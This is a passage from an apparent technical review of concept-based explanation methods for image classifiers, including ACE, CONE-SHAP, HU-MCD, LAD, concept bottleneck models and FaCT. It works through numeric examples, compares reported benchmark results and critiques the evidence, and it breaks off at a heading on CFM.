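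It is less clear that the penalty produced the improvement. Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO in their ablations. When they varied λ on ImageNet, the KL divergence was 0.302 both at that setting and when λ was 10²⁰ times smaller, so the penalty had no measurable effect on the divergence at that setting. Every larger value they tried made the divergence worse. If the minimisation were exact, a larger λ could only lower the divergence on the fitted data or leave it the same. The optimiser may have stopped too early, or the fit to image crops may not have carried over to the test images. The 0.302 is also worse than CRAFT's 0.240, and the paper does not explain why it differs from the 0.220 in the main results for the same network, number of images and number of concepts.

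Across the two networks and three datasets, FACE also had a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of six cases. Adding a penalty to the objective cannot reduce this error, so some of the difference must come from the optimiser, the starting point or the data. But replacing the KL penalty with a squared error on the logits raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315, which suggests that the penalty does matter. The evidence for the penalty is strongest on CelebA, where λ was 100,000 and FACE's divergence was a fifth of CRAFT's.

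FACE extracts concepts for a whole class and does not explain single images, which Bhusal and colleagues list as a limitation. One could keep its concept vectors fixed and fit their strengths for a new image, as CRAFT does, but they did not test this. They also fitted FACE only to correctly classified images, which Fel and colleagues warn against, so its concepts may not include whatever caused a mistake.

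### What the choice of components leaves open

Two decompositions can reproduce the same activations and logit but assign different contributions to their concepts. Suppose an image has activations (2, 1) and the class weights are (1, 2). With the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the strengths are 2 and 1, and each concept contributes 2 to the logit. With (1, 0) and (1, 1), the strengths are 1 and 1, and the contributions are 1 and 3. The logit is 4 in both cases. If the first activation is at least as large as the second in every image, both decompositions are perfect non-negative factorisations, so neither reconstruction error nor a KL penalty favours one over the other.

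The starting point of the optimisation can therefore influence the explanation. Bhusal and colleagues tested this for FACE on the ImageNet class "golf". Starting from values computed from the activations, rather than from random values, reduced the final KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. It also raised a score for how well the concept vectors agreed across different subsets of the images from 0.64 to 0.84. This 2025 result covers only one class, but it shows that the same objective can yield a good or a poor explanation. Using a fixed starting point makes repeated runs agree, but that agreement doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

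The concepts can also depend on the number of components. Adding an eleventh component in PCA leaves the first ten unchanged, but NMF recomputes all of them, so "fur" may split in two or disappear. The number needed also varies between networks. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts covered 89% of the squared length of the weights in one ResNet-50, but only 49% in another trained with a newer procedure.

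Different methods can also disagree about the same classifier. For the CelebA label "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead, and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's better scores give this some support, but changing the hair colour without changing the face would test it more directly.

The components don't come with names. Achtibat and colleagues say they named theirs based on their own subjective reading of the example images. One channel, which they called "animal on branch", responded to feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures, so its name covers several patterns. The two "dots" channels show the opposite problem, where one idea is spread over several components.

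Evidence on how people cope with this is mixed. CRAFT's concepts helped participants predict a biased classifier, but in the 2025 study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants recognised only half of MCD's concepts. The tasks and the size of the components differed, since an MCD subspace can cover much more than a single NMF direction. Nobody has yet tested FACE on people, and the FACE paper acknowledges that the penalty could make concepts harder to interpret.

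### Cues that no vocabulary contained

Defenders of internal concepts reply that an unfamiliar component may be what an investigator needs. Vielhaben and colleagues chose not to push MCD's concepts towards human categories, because doing so could make a network look more understandable than it is. They accept that the results may confuse non-experts.

Heydari and colleagues provide a recent example from a car detector for drone images, and their method also applies to image classifiers. They used CRP's channel relevances to describe each detection in the training data and sorted the descriptions into four groups, which turned out to be white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. A new detection counts as unusual if its relevances differ too much from those of the nearest group.

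One unusual detection was a window in a roof, which the network had mistaken for a white car. The channel most relevant to the mistake responded to the side windows of white vehicles, and the network had relied on it more than it does for ordinary white cars. Few people would think to include "side windows of white vehicles" in a vocabulary before seeing the error, though they might well include "window" or "car". The method flagged the detection by comparing numbers, so it didn't need a name for the channel, which the researchers supplied afterwards from the example images. This is a single case that they chose to present, so it shows that an unnamed component can expose a mistake, but not how often it will.

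## Combining external regions or names with internal activations

Segments and words are easier to recognise than unnamed channels, but the target classifier may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Several methods therefore take regions or names from an outside source and use the classifier's activations to group them or test how well they fit.

### ACE: superpixels grouped by activations

ACE was an early method of this kind. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes and Inception-V3, a widely used classifier. For each class, it works as follows:

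1. SLIC cuts each of 50 training images three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture objects, parts and textures.
2. ACE enlarges every piece to the classifier's input size and records its activations at a late layer.
3. K-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, sorts the pieces into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre.
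4. ACE drops clusters that are small or whose pieces come from only a few images.
5. TCAV gives each remaining cluster an importance score for the class.

At most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces remain after step 3. Step 4 makes sense when explaining a class but can hide the cause of a single prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one police van photograph. ACE discards the grass as unrelated to the class, so if it had led the classifier to mislabel that photograph, the explanation would omit it.

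ACE can still find concepts that nobody thought to ask about. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. They also pasted pieces of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labeled more than 80% of these collages correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It could identify "zebra" from patches of skin without the animal's outline. Hiding segments could not separate texture from outline in this way. However, the collages describe a class rather than any one photograph.

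### Cropping, padding and stretching

ACE fills the space around each superpixel with grey and stretches the result to the classifier's input size without keeping the original proportions. Suppose a dog's tail fits in a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 25 high, and the classifier takes images of 299 by 299. Stretching makes the tail three times as long and 12 times as thick. It also makes a small ball and a large ball the same size.

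K-means therefore groups the network's responses to distorted pictures. Losing the scale has one advantage, because ACE could group two car windows even though one was twice as large. But if the classifier uses size to tell two objects apart, ACE's concepts cannot show this. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping works best for classifiers robust to changes in scale and proportion.

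### CONE-SHAP: scores for a single image

A TCAV score belongs to a class, so ACE gives "steering wheel" the same importance in every photograph of a car, including those with no steering wheel in view. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, kept ACE's way of finding concepts, with 20 clusters instead of 25, and replaced the score. Their method, CONE-SHAP, hides segments of the image and measures the fall in the logit:

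v(S) = z_k(x) − z_k(x without S),

where S is a set of segments. It then uses the Shapley value to divide this fall among the segments.

Three cuts per image produce about 145 segments, far too many for exact Shapley values. CONE-SHAP therefore assumes that a segment interacts only with its neighbours, those that touch it or belong to the same concept. It draws five neighbours at random and calculates the segment's Shapley value within that group while the rest of the image stays visible. A concept's importance in the image is the sum of its segments' values.

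The earlier photograph of a dog, a ball and grass shows how the shortcut changes the scores. For comparison, this example uses the earlier probabilities instead of logits. Suppose the dog and the ball each touch the grass but not each other. CONE-SHAP keeps the dog visible when it scores the ball. Hiding the ball lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 with the grass visible, and from 0.70 to 0.60 without it, so the ball receives 0.10, compared with its exact Shapley value of 0.075. The dog receives 0.65 and the grass 0.15, which brings the total to 0.90, while the exact values add up to 0.85. CONE-SHAP computes each score from a different small group of regions, so the scores need not add up to 0.85.

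In one photograph of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a score of 0.49. In another, where the window was out of sight, the body came first. To test the method, Li and colleagues removed or added the most important concepts for 20 ImageNet classes and measured Inception-V3's accuracy:

| Method | After removing the top concept | After removing the top five | With only the top concept | With only the top five |
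|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.0% | 17.9% | 11.6% | 48.6% |
| Hiding one segment at a time | 34.6% | 8.4% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values by random sampling | 34.5% | 5.9% | 44.6% | 63.4% |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2% | 4.7% | 46.6% | 67.8% |

CONE-SHAP did best throughout, but hiding one segment at a time achieved most of the improvement over ACE, so measuring the classifier's output directly seems to matter more than the choice of neighbours. These results are for scores averaged over a class. For single images, Li and colleagues compared heatmaps only by eye, so the evidence for the method's main advantage over ACE is a handful of examples.

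### Running the network on one segment

CONE-SHAP still stretches segments before clustering them and masks segments with a fixed colour, which can mislead a classifier. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) note that a ResNet becomes more likely to predict "maze" or "crossword" when small square patches are missing from a picture. Black masks led their ResNet-50 to mistake prairie grouse for black grouse. The shape of a mask can also reveal the object it hides, as with a black patch shaped like a pair of sunglasses.

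Their alternative, layer masking, passes both the image and a mask through the network. Most layers of a ResNet are convolutions, which compute each output from a small window of inputs. At each such layer, layer masking does the following:

1. It sets the hidden cells to zero.
2. It fills a band along the edge of the visible region with the average of the neighbouring visible cells, until the band is as wide as the layer's window.
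3. It applies the layer as usual.
4. It updates the mask so that an output counts as visible if its window contained at least one visible cell.

In symbols, a layer g becomes

g_m(x, m) = ( g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m) ),

where m is the mask, Pad does steps 1 and 2, and MaxPool does step 4.

Step 2 prevents false edges. If a row contains 6, 6 and then two hidden cells, filling those cells with zeros gives 6, 6, 0, 0, and an edge detector responds to the drop. Filling them from their neighbours gives 6, 6, 6, 6, which has no edge. At the end of the network, layer masking averages only over visible locations, so a segment's small size does not lower its average activation. If 7 of the 49 locations are visible and a channel has the value 14 at each, this average is 14, while averaging over all 49 with zeros at the hidden locations would give 2.

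Balasubramanian and Feizi progressively removed parts of each image in random order and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. With square patches, the area was 0.18 for black masks, 0.24 for grey masks and 0.58 for layer masking. With SLIC superpixels, the values were closer together, at 0.35, 0.42 and 0.54 respectively. For a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, grey masks matched or outperformed layer masking on average, but the network still used the mask's shape for some classes, including sunglasses.

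### HU-MCD: clean segments in the network's feature space

Grobrügge and colleagues combined SAM, layer masking and MCD's logit split in Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (HU-MCD). They tested it on a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes, with 400 training images per class.

1. SAM divides each image, and HU-MCD takes the finest division, ignoring segments that cover less than 1% of the picture.
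2. Layer masking runs the ResNet-50 on each segment alone, in its original size and position, and returns 2,048 activations.
3. Sparse subspace clustering groups the segments by these activations. The number of clusters equals the average number of segments per image.
4. As in MCD, PCA turns each cluster into a subspace, and a remainder covers everything outside the concepts.
5. For a new image, SAM finds the segments, and HU-MCD assigns each one to the concept whose subspace responds most strongly. MCD's split then gives each concept's contribution to the logit.

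Step 3 gives SAM some influence over the grouping as well as the regions. If each photograph has five segments but the dogs lie on grass, snow and sofas, the class contains more than five kinds of thing, so some backgrounds have to share a cluster.

Grobrügge and colleagues also changed layer masking. The filled band can erase the shape of a small segment, such as a car tyre, so they apply the mask only after the first convolution and keep a few pixels of the surroundings. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they first shrink the mask, because such a segment is often a background with a hole in it, and the pixels around a dog-shaped hole would show the dog's outline.

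Grouping by activations could help show whether a classifier recognises a golden retriever by its fur or its outline. A classifier that recognises fur should place the dog near a fur rug, while one that recognises outlines should place it near a bronze statue of a dog, and the concept's example images would show which. HU-MCD could make this comparison because it can draw images from the whole training set, but the experiments drew them from one class at a time. A cluster built only from golden retriever photographs is unlikely to contain many rugs or statues.

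In the logit split, a segment's contributions add up to the logit the network would give that segment alone, so the totals for all segments may not add up to the full image's logit. Suppose the logit for "golden retriever" is 7 for the dog alone, 2 for the grass and 1 for the ball. These add up to 10, but the logit for the full photograph could be 8.5. For the insertion and deletion tests, Grobrügge and colleagues averaged the segments' scores for each concept, so the exact sum does not carry over to the ranking they tested.

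### How HU-MCD did with people and in masking tests

In the user study, 41 online participants each matched five highlighted regions per method to concepts. They chose from five concepts from the same class, each shown with ten example images.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts that participants recognised | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
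| Recognised and given a distinct description | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Participants' descriptions of the concepts partly explain HU-MCD's large lead. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept, which suggests that many of MCD's concepts looked alike. ACE did far worse than in its own 2019 study, where 30 participants identified the odd piece out of six 99% of the time, but choosing among five concepts of one class is a harder task.

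The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, which raises all the averages. They treated 20% as chance, but participants could choose up to three concepts per question. More importantly, matching one cut-out to similar cut-outs shows that the concepts are coherent, but not that participants understood why the classifier chose a label. The study also compares complete methods, so it cannot separate the effect of SAM from those of layer masking and clustering.

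Grobrügge and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests on 500 validation images. HU-MCD beat ACE and MCD on both tests, but the paper shows only the curves. On insertion, ACE did about as well as a random order, and HU-MCD's lead over MCD was smaller, with the two comparable in places. ACE was at a disadvantage because its TCAV scores rank concepts for the class, while the other two methods rank them for each image. The tests also left out concepts that appear in less than 75% of the images, although a rare concept may explain an unusual prediction.

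### LAD: choosing the names first

HU-MCD's concepts have clean outlines but no names. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, published in July 2026, uses outside sources for the names instead. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts from ICE's factorisation of the activations A into concept strengths S and concept vectors P. ICE learns both S and P, while LAD fills in S from language and learns only P:

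1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, proposes 25 phrases of two or three words for the class. For "cat" these might include "pointy ears" and "green eyes". Filters remove the class name, vague words such as "object", and near-duplicates.
2. For each location in a 7-by-7 grid, LAD draws a small red circle on a copy of the image and asks CLIP how well the copy fits each phrase. The 49 scores for a phrase form its map, and the maps become the columns of S.
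3. LAD keeps S fixed and finds the non-negative P that minimises ½‖A − SP‖². The target classifier does not change.
4. For a new image, LAD keeps P fixed and finds the non-negative S that best reproduces the activations. CLIP plays no part in this step.

The circle marks a spot, but CLIP receives the whole image, so a phrase can score highly at a spot it doesn't describe. In principle, step 3 can correct this by giving a small vector to any phrase whose map does not fit the activations.

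For a single image, LAD lists the named concepts with a map and a percentage for each. The percentage for concept j is

c_j = ‖s_j‖ ‖p_j‖ / Σ_i ‖s_i‖ ‖p_i‖,

where s_j lists the concept's strengths at all locations and p_j is its vector. This describes the concept's share of the reconstructed activations, and the formula does not contain the class weights. Two classifiers with the same encoder and opposite weights would receive the same percentages for the same image. LAD works at the last layer, so one could calculate each concept's contribution to the logit as ICE does, and that would be the better number to show.

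### What the LAD experiments found

The main experiments covered 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34 and 364 scene classes from Places365 with a ResNet-50. Two medical tests used a DenseNet-121 for photographs of the retina and a ConvNeXt-Small for skin lesions, with a medical version of CLIP supplying the maps. Higher scores are better for both insertion and deletion:

| Test | LAD | FACE | CRAFT | ICE |
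|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.918 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet, deletion | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.808 | 0.545 |
| Places365, insertion | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.887 |
| Places365, deletion | 0.880 | 0.919 | 0.828 | 0.631 |
| Retina, insertion | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Retina, deletion | 0.954 | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.455 |
| Skin lesions, insertion | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.940 | not reported |
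| Skin lesions, deletion | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.366 | not reported |

On ordinary photographs, LAD did best on insertion and FACE did best on deletion. The researchers attribute this difference to LAD being limited to named concepts, while FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction. LAD's clearest success was on retinal images, and the researchers suggest that the signs of these diseases occupy small areas that named concepts can capture. With MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, LAD kept a deletion score of 0.946, while the scores for FACE and CRAFT fell to about 0.8 and varied widely between classes.

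LAD kept the classifier's label on practically every image in the main tests, which is a good result for 25 concepts chosen before anyone looked at the activations. It is faster than FACE only when the phrases and CLIP maps already exist, because generating the phrases takes 15 seconds and computing the maps takes 6.5. The paper's claim that LAD needs less computation is based on the fitting time, which is 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 for FACE.

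### What the language contributes

To test whether the words matter, the researchers let the method learn S as well as P, which turns it into ordinary NMF on the same activations. The label stayed the same on almost every image, and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the words affect which concept vectors the method finds, as well as naming them.

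The fixed maps clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show that their meaning does, because it replaced fixed maps with learned ones and never tried fixed maps for the wrong words. If maps for "wet cobblestones" and "brass buttons" gave "cat" a deletion score near 0.90, the score would be due to fixing S rather than to the phrases. FACE and CRAFT scored 0.939 and 0.808 without language, so a high deletion score does not require it.

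A deletion score can also be high because one concept vector lies close to the average activation for the class. Removing that vector destroys most of the evidence for the class, whatever the concept is named. There is some reason to check for this, because increasing the number of phrases from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956 but reduced the reconstruction error only from 1.477 to 1.382. The extra phrases therefore added little to the description of the activations.

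### Whether the name still fits

LAD uses CLIP to match phrases to concept vectors only during fitting. Afterwards, it uses the vector alone to locate the phrase in an image. Suppose CLIP gives "floppy ears" a strength of 1 at the dog's head in every training image and 0 elsewhere. The classifier responds to muzzles but not ears, with activations (3, 0) at the head. The best vector for "floppy ears" is then (3, 0). In a new photograph, a dog with pricked ears has the same muzzle and the same activations, so LAD reports "floppy ears" with a strength of 1, where CLIP would have given a lower one. LAD has detected the muzzle, which the classifier does use, but labelled it "floppy ears".

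This can happen easily on a 7-by-7 grid, where one cell of a typical 224-by-224 image is 32 pixels wide and may contain an ear, an eye and part of the muzzle. The paper compares the concept scores before and after optimisation on 50 images. The scores start fairly even, following CLIP, and then spread out. The researchers take this as evidence that the network's activations determine which concepts remain. But the change also moves the scores away from CLIP, the only source that linked them to words. The paper's evidence that the names fit is mainly example images, with no user study of the names and no comparison with outlined objects.

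Those examples include both successes and failures. "Maple neck" landed on the neck of the guitar in several photographs. On skin lesions, "fluid filled" formed a ring around the edge, and "skin irregularity" surrounded a mole but left its dark centre blank. The researchers report this as a limitation and link it to the deletion score of 0.418, since removing concepts at the border leaves the evidence in the middle. With a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them at every layer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. The deletion score was 0.02, partly because the test left intact a separate summary vector that this network uses to make its prediction.

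"Cold blooded" would be a poor name even in the right place, because it does not describe anything visible. A simple way to check the names for a new image would be to run CLIP again and compare its map for each phrase with LAD's. A clear disagreement would be a reason to distrust the name, though agreement would not prove it right, since CLIP also makes mistakes.

### Cues without a segment or a name

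HU-MCD ignores segments that cover less than 1% of the image, so a photographer's watermark of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers 0.8% of a 224-by-224 image, cannot become a concept of its own. A colour cast over the whole picture and the position of a ball relative to a dog's mouth cannot become concepts either, because SAM does not cut them out as segments. If the classifier uses such a cue, the cue's effect on the logit is split between the concepts whose subspaces overlap with it and the remainder.

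LAD does not depend on finding image segments, but its language model receives only the name of the class. The model can suggest the usual surroundings, such as "player shoes" and "crowd in the background" for "basketball", but it is much less likely to suggest a watermark that happens to appear in one dataset.

Suppose the vocabulary contains "fur", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and "grass", with (0, 1, 0.5). A photograph shows fur and a watermark but no grass, and its activations are (2, 0, 1), where the third number is the response to the watermark. The best non-negative fit gives fur a strength of 2 and grass a strength of 0.4, because only the grass vector can account for any of the third number. LAD's percentages are then 82% fur and 18% grass.

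If the class weights are (1, 0, 3), the logit is 5. Fur contributes 2, the non-existent grass 0.6, and the reconstruction error 2.4. Nearly half of the logit comes from something missing from the explanation, yet the percentages still add up to 100. MCD's split of the same activations would also assign 0.6 to grass, but it would list the other 2.4 as the remainder. LAD could also report the error's contribution beside those of the named concepts. When that contribution is large, the user could find where in the image the error is greatest and add a phrase for whatever is there.

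## Building the concepts into the classifier

LAD can leave out part of the logit because the classifier never used LAD's concepts. Anyone who is free to change the classifier can avoid this problem by building one that turns the image into concept scores and computes its logits from those scores. The contributions shown to the user are then the terms of the sum that produced the label, so the explanation needs no surrogate and has no error term.

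This guarantee covers only the arithmetic. If someone swapped the names "fur" and "grass" on two of the scores, the contributions would still add up to the logit. The explanation also describes only the new classifier, which may reach its labels differently from the one it replaced.

### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model (CBM) in 2020. One network predicts concepts from the image, and a second function predicts the class from those concepts. In the original version, the first network was trained on concept labels supplied by people. A user who notices a wrong concept score can correct it, and the model then recomputes the class.

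Training can make the concept scores carry information that the concept names don't describe. Suppose a CBM has to tell golden retrievers from Labradors using only the concept "floppy ears". Both breeds have floppy ears, so the true concept can't improve on the 50% accuracy of guessing. But the network could learn to output 0.95 for golden retrievers and 0.85 for Labradors, and the second function could then label every dog correctly with a threshold of 0.90. The concept predictions would also look perfect, since both scores round to 1.

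Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the model's accuracy minus the highest accuracy any predictor could achieve from the true concepts. In this example, the difference is 50 percentage points. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user changes a Labrador's score from 0.85 to the correct value of 1, the label changes to "golden retriever".

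*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about the label, as in this example, from leakage about other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label. The test trains one classifier to predict the label from the true values of these concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the scores contain information about the label that the true values don't.

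### SEG-MIL-CBM: adding up evidence from segments

Most CBMs give each concept one score for the whole image. SEG-MIL-CBM scores concepts separately in each segment. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, describe the following steps:

1. CLIP compares the image with a fixed list of phrases, and the method keeps the best 32 or 64.
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that accepts text, draws boxes around whatever matches each phrase, and SAM turns the boxes into masks.
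3. The method drops masks that are very small or cover more than half the image, and merges masks that overlap heavily.
4. An image encoder processes each segment, and a linear layer turns the result into a list of concept scores, c_i for segment i.
5. A small network gives each segment an attention weight α_ik for label k. The weights add up to 1 over the segments.

Leaving out an optional adjustment for segment size, the logit is

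z_k = Σ_i α_ik (w_k · c_i + b_k).

Suppose the attention weights for the photograph of the dog with a ball on grass are 0.7 for the dog, 0.1 for the ball and 0.2 for the grass. Their scores for "golden retriever" are 11, 2 and 3, and there is no constant. Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 7.7, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 8.5. If fur supplies 8 of the dog's 11 points and ears supply 3, the explanation can split the 7.7 into 5.6 for fur and 2.1 for ears.

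These numbers are exact, but they don't show what would happen without a segment. If the method had not found the grass, the attention weights of the dog and the ball would rise to 0.875 and 0.125, and the logit would be 9.9. So although the grass contributes 0.6 to the sum, its presence lowers the logit by about 1.4. The logit is a weighted average, so any segment that scores below the average pulls it down.

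### Testing the segments and the names

Eisenberg and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on 3,000 photographs from CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. They removed a segment by setting its encoded activations to zero and then recomputed the whole prediction, including the attention weights.

| Segments ranked by | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Label kept with only the top segment | Label changed without the top five |
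|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contribution | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Attention weight alone | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% | 22.2% |
| Concept evidence alone | 0.474 | 0.650 | 83.5% | 19.8% |
| Segment size | 0.475 | 0.657 | 84.8% | 18.3% |
| Random order | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% | 6.9% |

The full contribution did best, but the attention weight without the concepts did practically as well, and the concept evidence alone did no better overall than segment size. The researchers acknowledge that the test mainly shows that the model selects relevant regions.

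Removing the five most important segments left the label unchanged in 78% of images, which is also surprising. Overlapping segments may explain this. A wing that covers a fifth of a bird does not overlap enough with the bird's segment to be merged with it, so the wing is still visible in that segment after its own is removed.

To check the names, the researchers matched 279 of the model's 369 concepts to bird attributes that people had marked in the photographs. Ranking attributes by concept contribution gave a mean average precision of 18.4%, compared with 17.1% for a control that used attention to rank the names and 11.2% for a random order. However, only 26.3% of the five highest-ranked attributes were marked as present, compared with 29.9% for the control. Users are likely to read only the first few names, so these results only weakly support the explanations they would see.

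The training objective includes a term that keeps the concept scores close to CLIP's scores for the same segment. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed this term on another bird dataset, accuracy stayed about the same. Without it, the contributions would still add up exactly, but nothing would tie each score to the concept it is named after.

They also tried to make the CUB classifier use fewer concepts. With about five active concepts, its accuracy fell close to chance, while weaker limits left most of the concepts in use. Some loss was inevitable, since five yes-or-no concepts have only 32 combinations and so could identify at most 32 of the 200 species. An explanation of one photograph can still be short, because it needs only the concepts that matter for that photograph. But the paper does not report how many concepts account for most of a single logit, so a list of five could leave out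 much of the evidence.

### Accuracy when the background is misleading

On ordinary benchmarks, SEG-MIL-CBM was somewhat less accurate than a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. On CUB, it scored 77.4% and the linear classifier scored 81.0%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the scores were 85.3% and 86.4%.

Two other datasets contain misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds places most land birds and water birds on matching backgrounds. Pawrious, which the researchers created, contains generated pictures of companion dogs and working dogs. In its training set, 90% of the companion dogs are on snow and 90% of the working dogs are in jungle. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of animal and background it handles worst.

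| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 75.6% |
| Label-Free CBM (whole-image concepts) | 81.8% | 54.6% | 94.7% | 46.7% |
| SALF-CBM (concept maps) | 78.9% | 65.1% | not reported | not reported |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% | 97.7% | 87.4% |
| GroupDRO (no concepts) | 96.0% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 86.7% |

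SEG-MIL-CBM had the best worst-group accuracy of the concept models. On Waterbirds, though, its average accuracy was almost 12 points below that of ordinary training, and GroupDRO, which uses group labels to train for the worst group, beat it on both measures. The Label-Free CBM's result on Pawrious shows that a concept bottleneck does not by itself stop a classifier from using the background, because the classifier can rely on "snow" if that is one of the concepts.

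It is unclear how much dividing the image into segments helped. In a separate comparison on Waterbirds, giving the same model the whole image as one segment reduced worst-group accuracy only from 71.3% to 68.7%, and repeated runs varied by more than a point. In another test, on 1,000 images, combining all the segments into one picture and blanking out the rest raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from hiding the background outside the masks rather than from scoring each segment separately.

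Relying on SAM is also riskier here than in Explain Any Concept. Because the classifier takes only the segments as input, a bad segment can change the predicted label as well as the explanation.

### FaCT: learned concepts in a redesigned network

FaCT, from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, uses concepts learned from the network's own activations. It starts with a B-cos network, whose layers replace the usual computation with

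output = (w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where x is the input, w is a weight vector of length 1, and B is a fixed number. With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2. For a given image, every layer is a weighted sum of its inputs. Multiplying the layers' weights together therefore splits the logit exactly among the pixels.

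FaCT inserts a sparse autoencoder at one or more layers and passes only its reconstruction to the rest of the network, so the reconstruction error plays no part in the prediction. The autoencoder has no constants, so the concepts' contributions add up to the logit, and the pixels' contributions add up to each concept's activation. In a photograph of a school bus, for example, an early-layer concept for yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit.

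As with attention, an input's exact share of the output can differ from the effect of removing that input. Removing the second input in the example above changes x to (3, 0) and lowers the cosine to 0.6. The output falls by 3.92, to 1.08, although the second input's contribution was 3.2. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested removal on 400 images and found that deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced the logit faster than deleting them in order of gradients or Sobol indices. Their Sobol estimate was rougher than CRAFT's, because with thousands of concepts the usual number of samples would have required too much computation.

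The tests also showed that a few early-layer concepts were active in every image and that deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. They are part of the computation, but a reader can't learn anything specific about a photograph from them.

All classes in FaCT share one set of concepts, which helps explain its mistakes. When FaCT labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", both labels drew on concepts that the researchers described as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. An automatic method that uses CLIP named the sports-shirt concept "rugby" and the limbs concept "flexible", even after the researchers chose the best of three suggestions for each.

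On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the original B-cos networks for all the selected layers and architectures. This drop comes from adding the autoencoder, not from replacing an ordinary ResNet-50. The paper plots the accuracy of ordinary networks for comparison but does not state how much it differs from FaCT's.

### Measuring consistency with an outside model

A concept is easier to understand if it marks similar things in different images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measure this with the C²-score, which uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. For each image, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that activated the concept, giving more weight to pixels that contributed more. This produces one vector e_I for image I. The consistency of the concept is

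Σ S_I S_J cos(e_I, e_J),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images, and S_I is image I's share of the concept's total activation. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus the consistency of a concept that marks random regions. FaCT scored 0.37 in the last block of a ResNet-50, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the B-cos network.

The subtraction matters when comparing methods whose concepts belong to one class. Random regions had a consistency of almost zero across ImageNet but 0.40 within a single class, because DINOv2 already produces similar features for images of the same class.

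The score avoids human annotations, which often have no outline for a concept such as "grass" or "ship mast", but it relies on another outside standard, DINOv2. If FaCT found a pattern that DINOv2 does not represent, the pattern would look inconsistent even if the classifier used it reliably. The researchers acknowledge that DINOv2's limits are an open question. In their user study, the score's ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with each of the 38 participants' ratings, and strongly (above 0.7) for 20 of them.

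In that study, participants saw ten example images for each concept and rated how interpretable it was on a scale of 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts much more interpretable than B-cos channels, though the study did not include concepts from methods such as CRAFT. Adding maps of where each concept occurred raised the average rating of early-layer concepts by about 0.5. The plotted results for the maps cover concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without them, and some of those low scores would have risen on a second rating even without maps. Participants did not have to predict or explain any of the classifier's decisions.

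### CFM: naming the learned concepts

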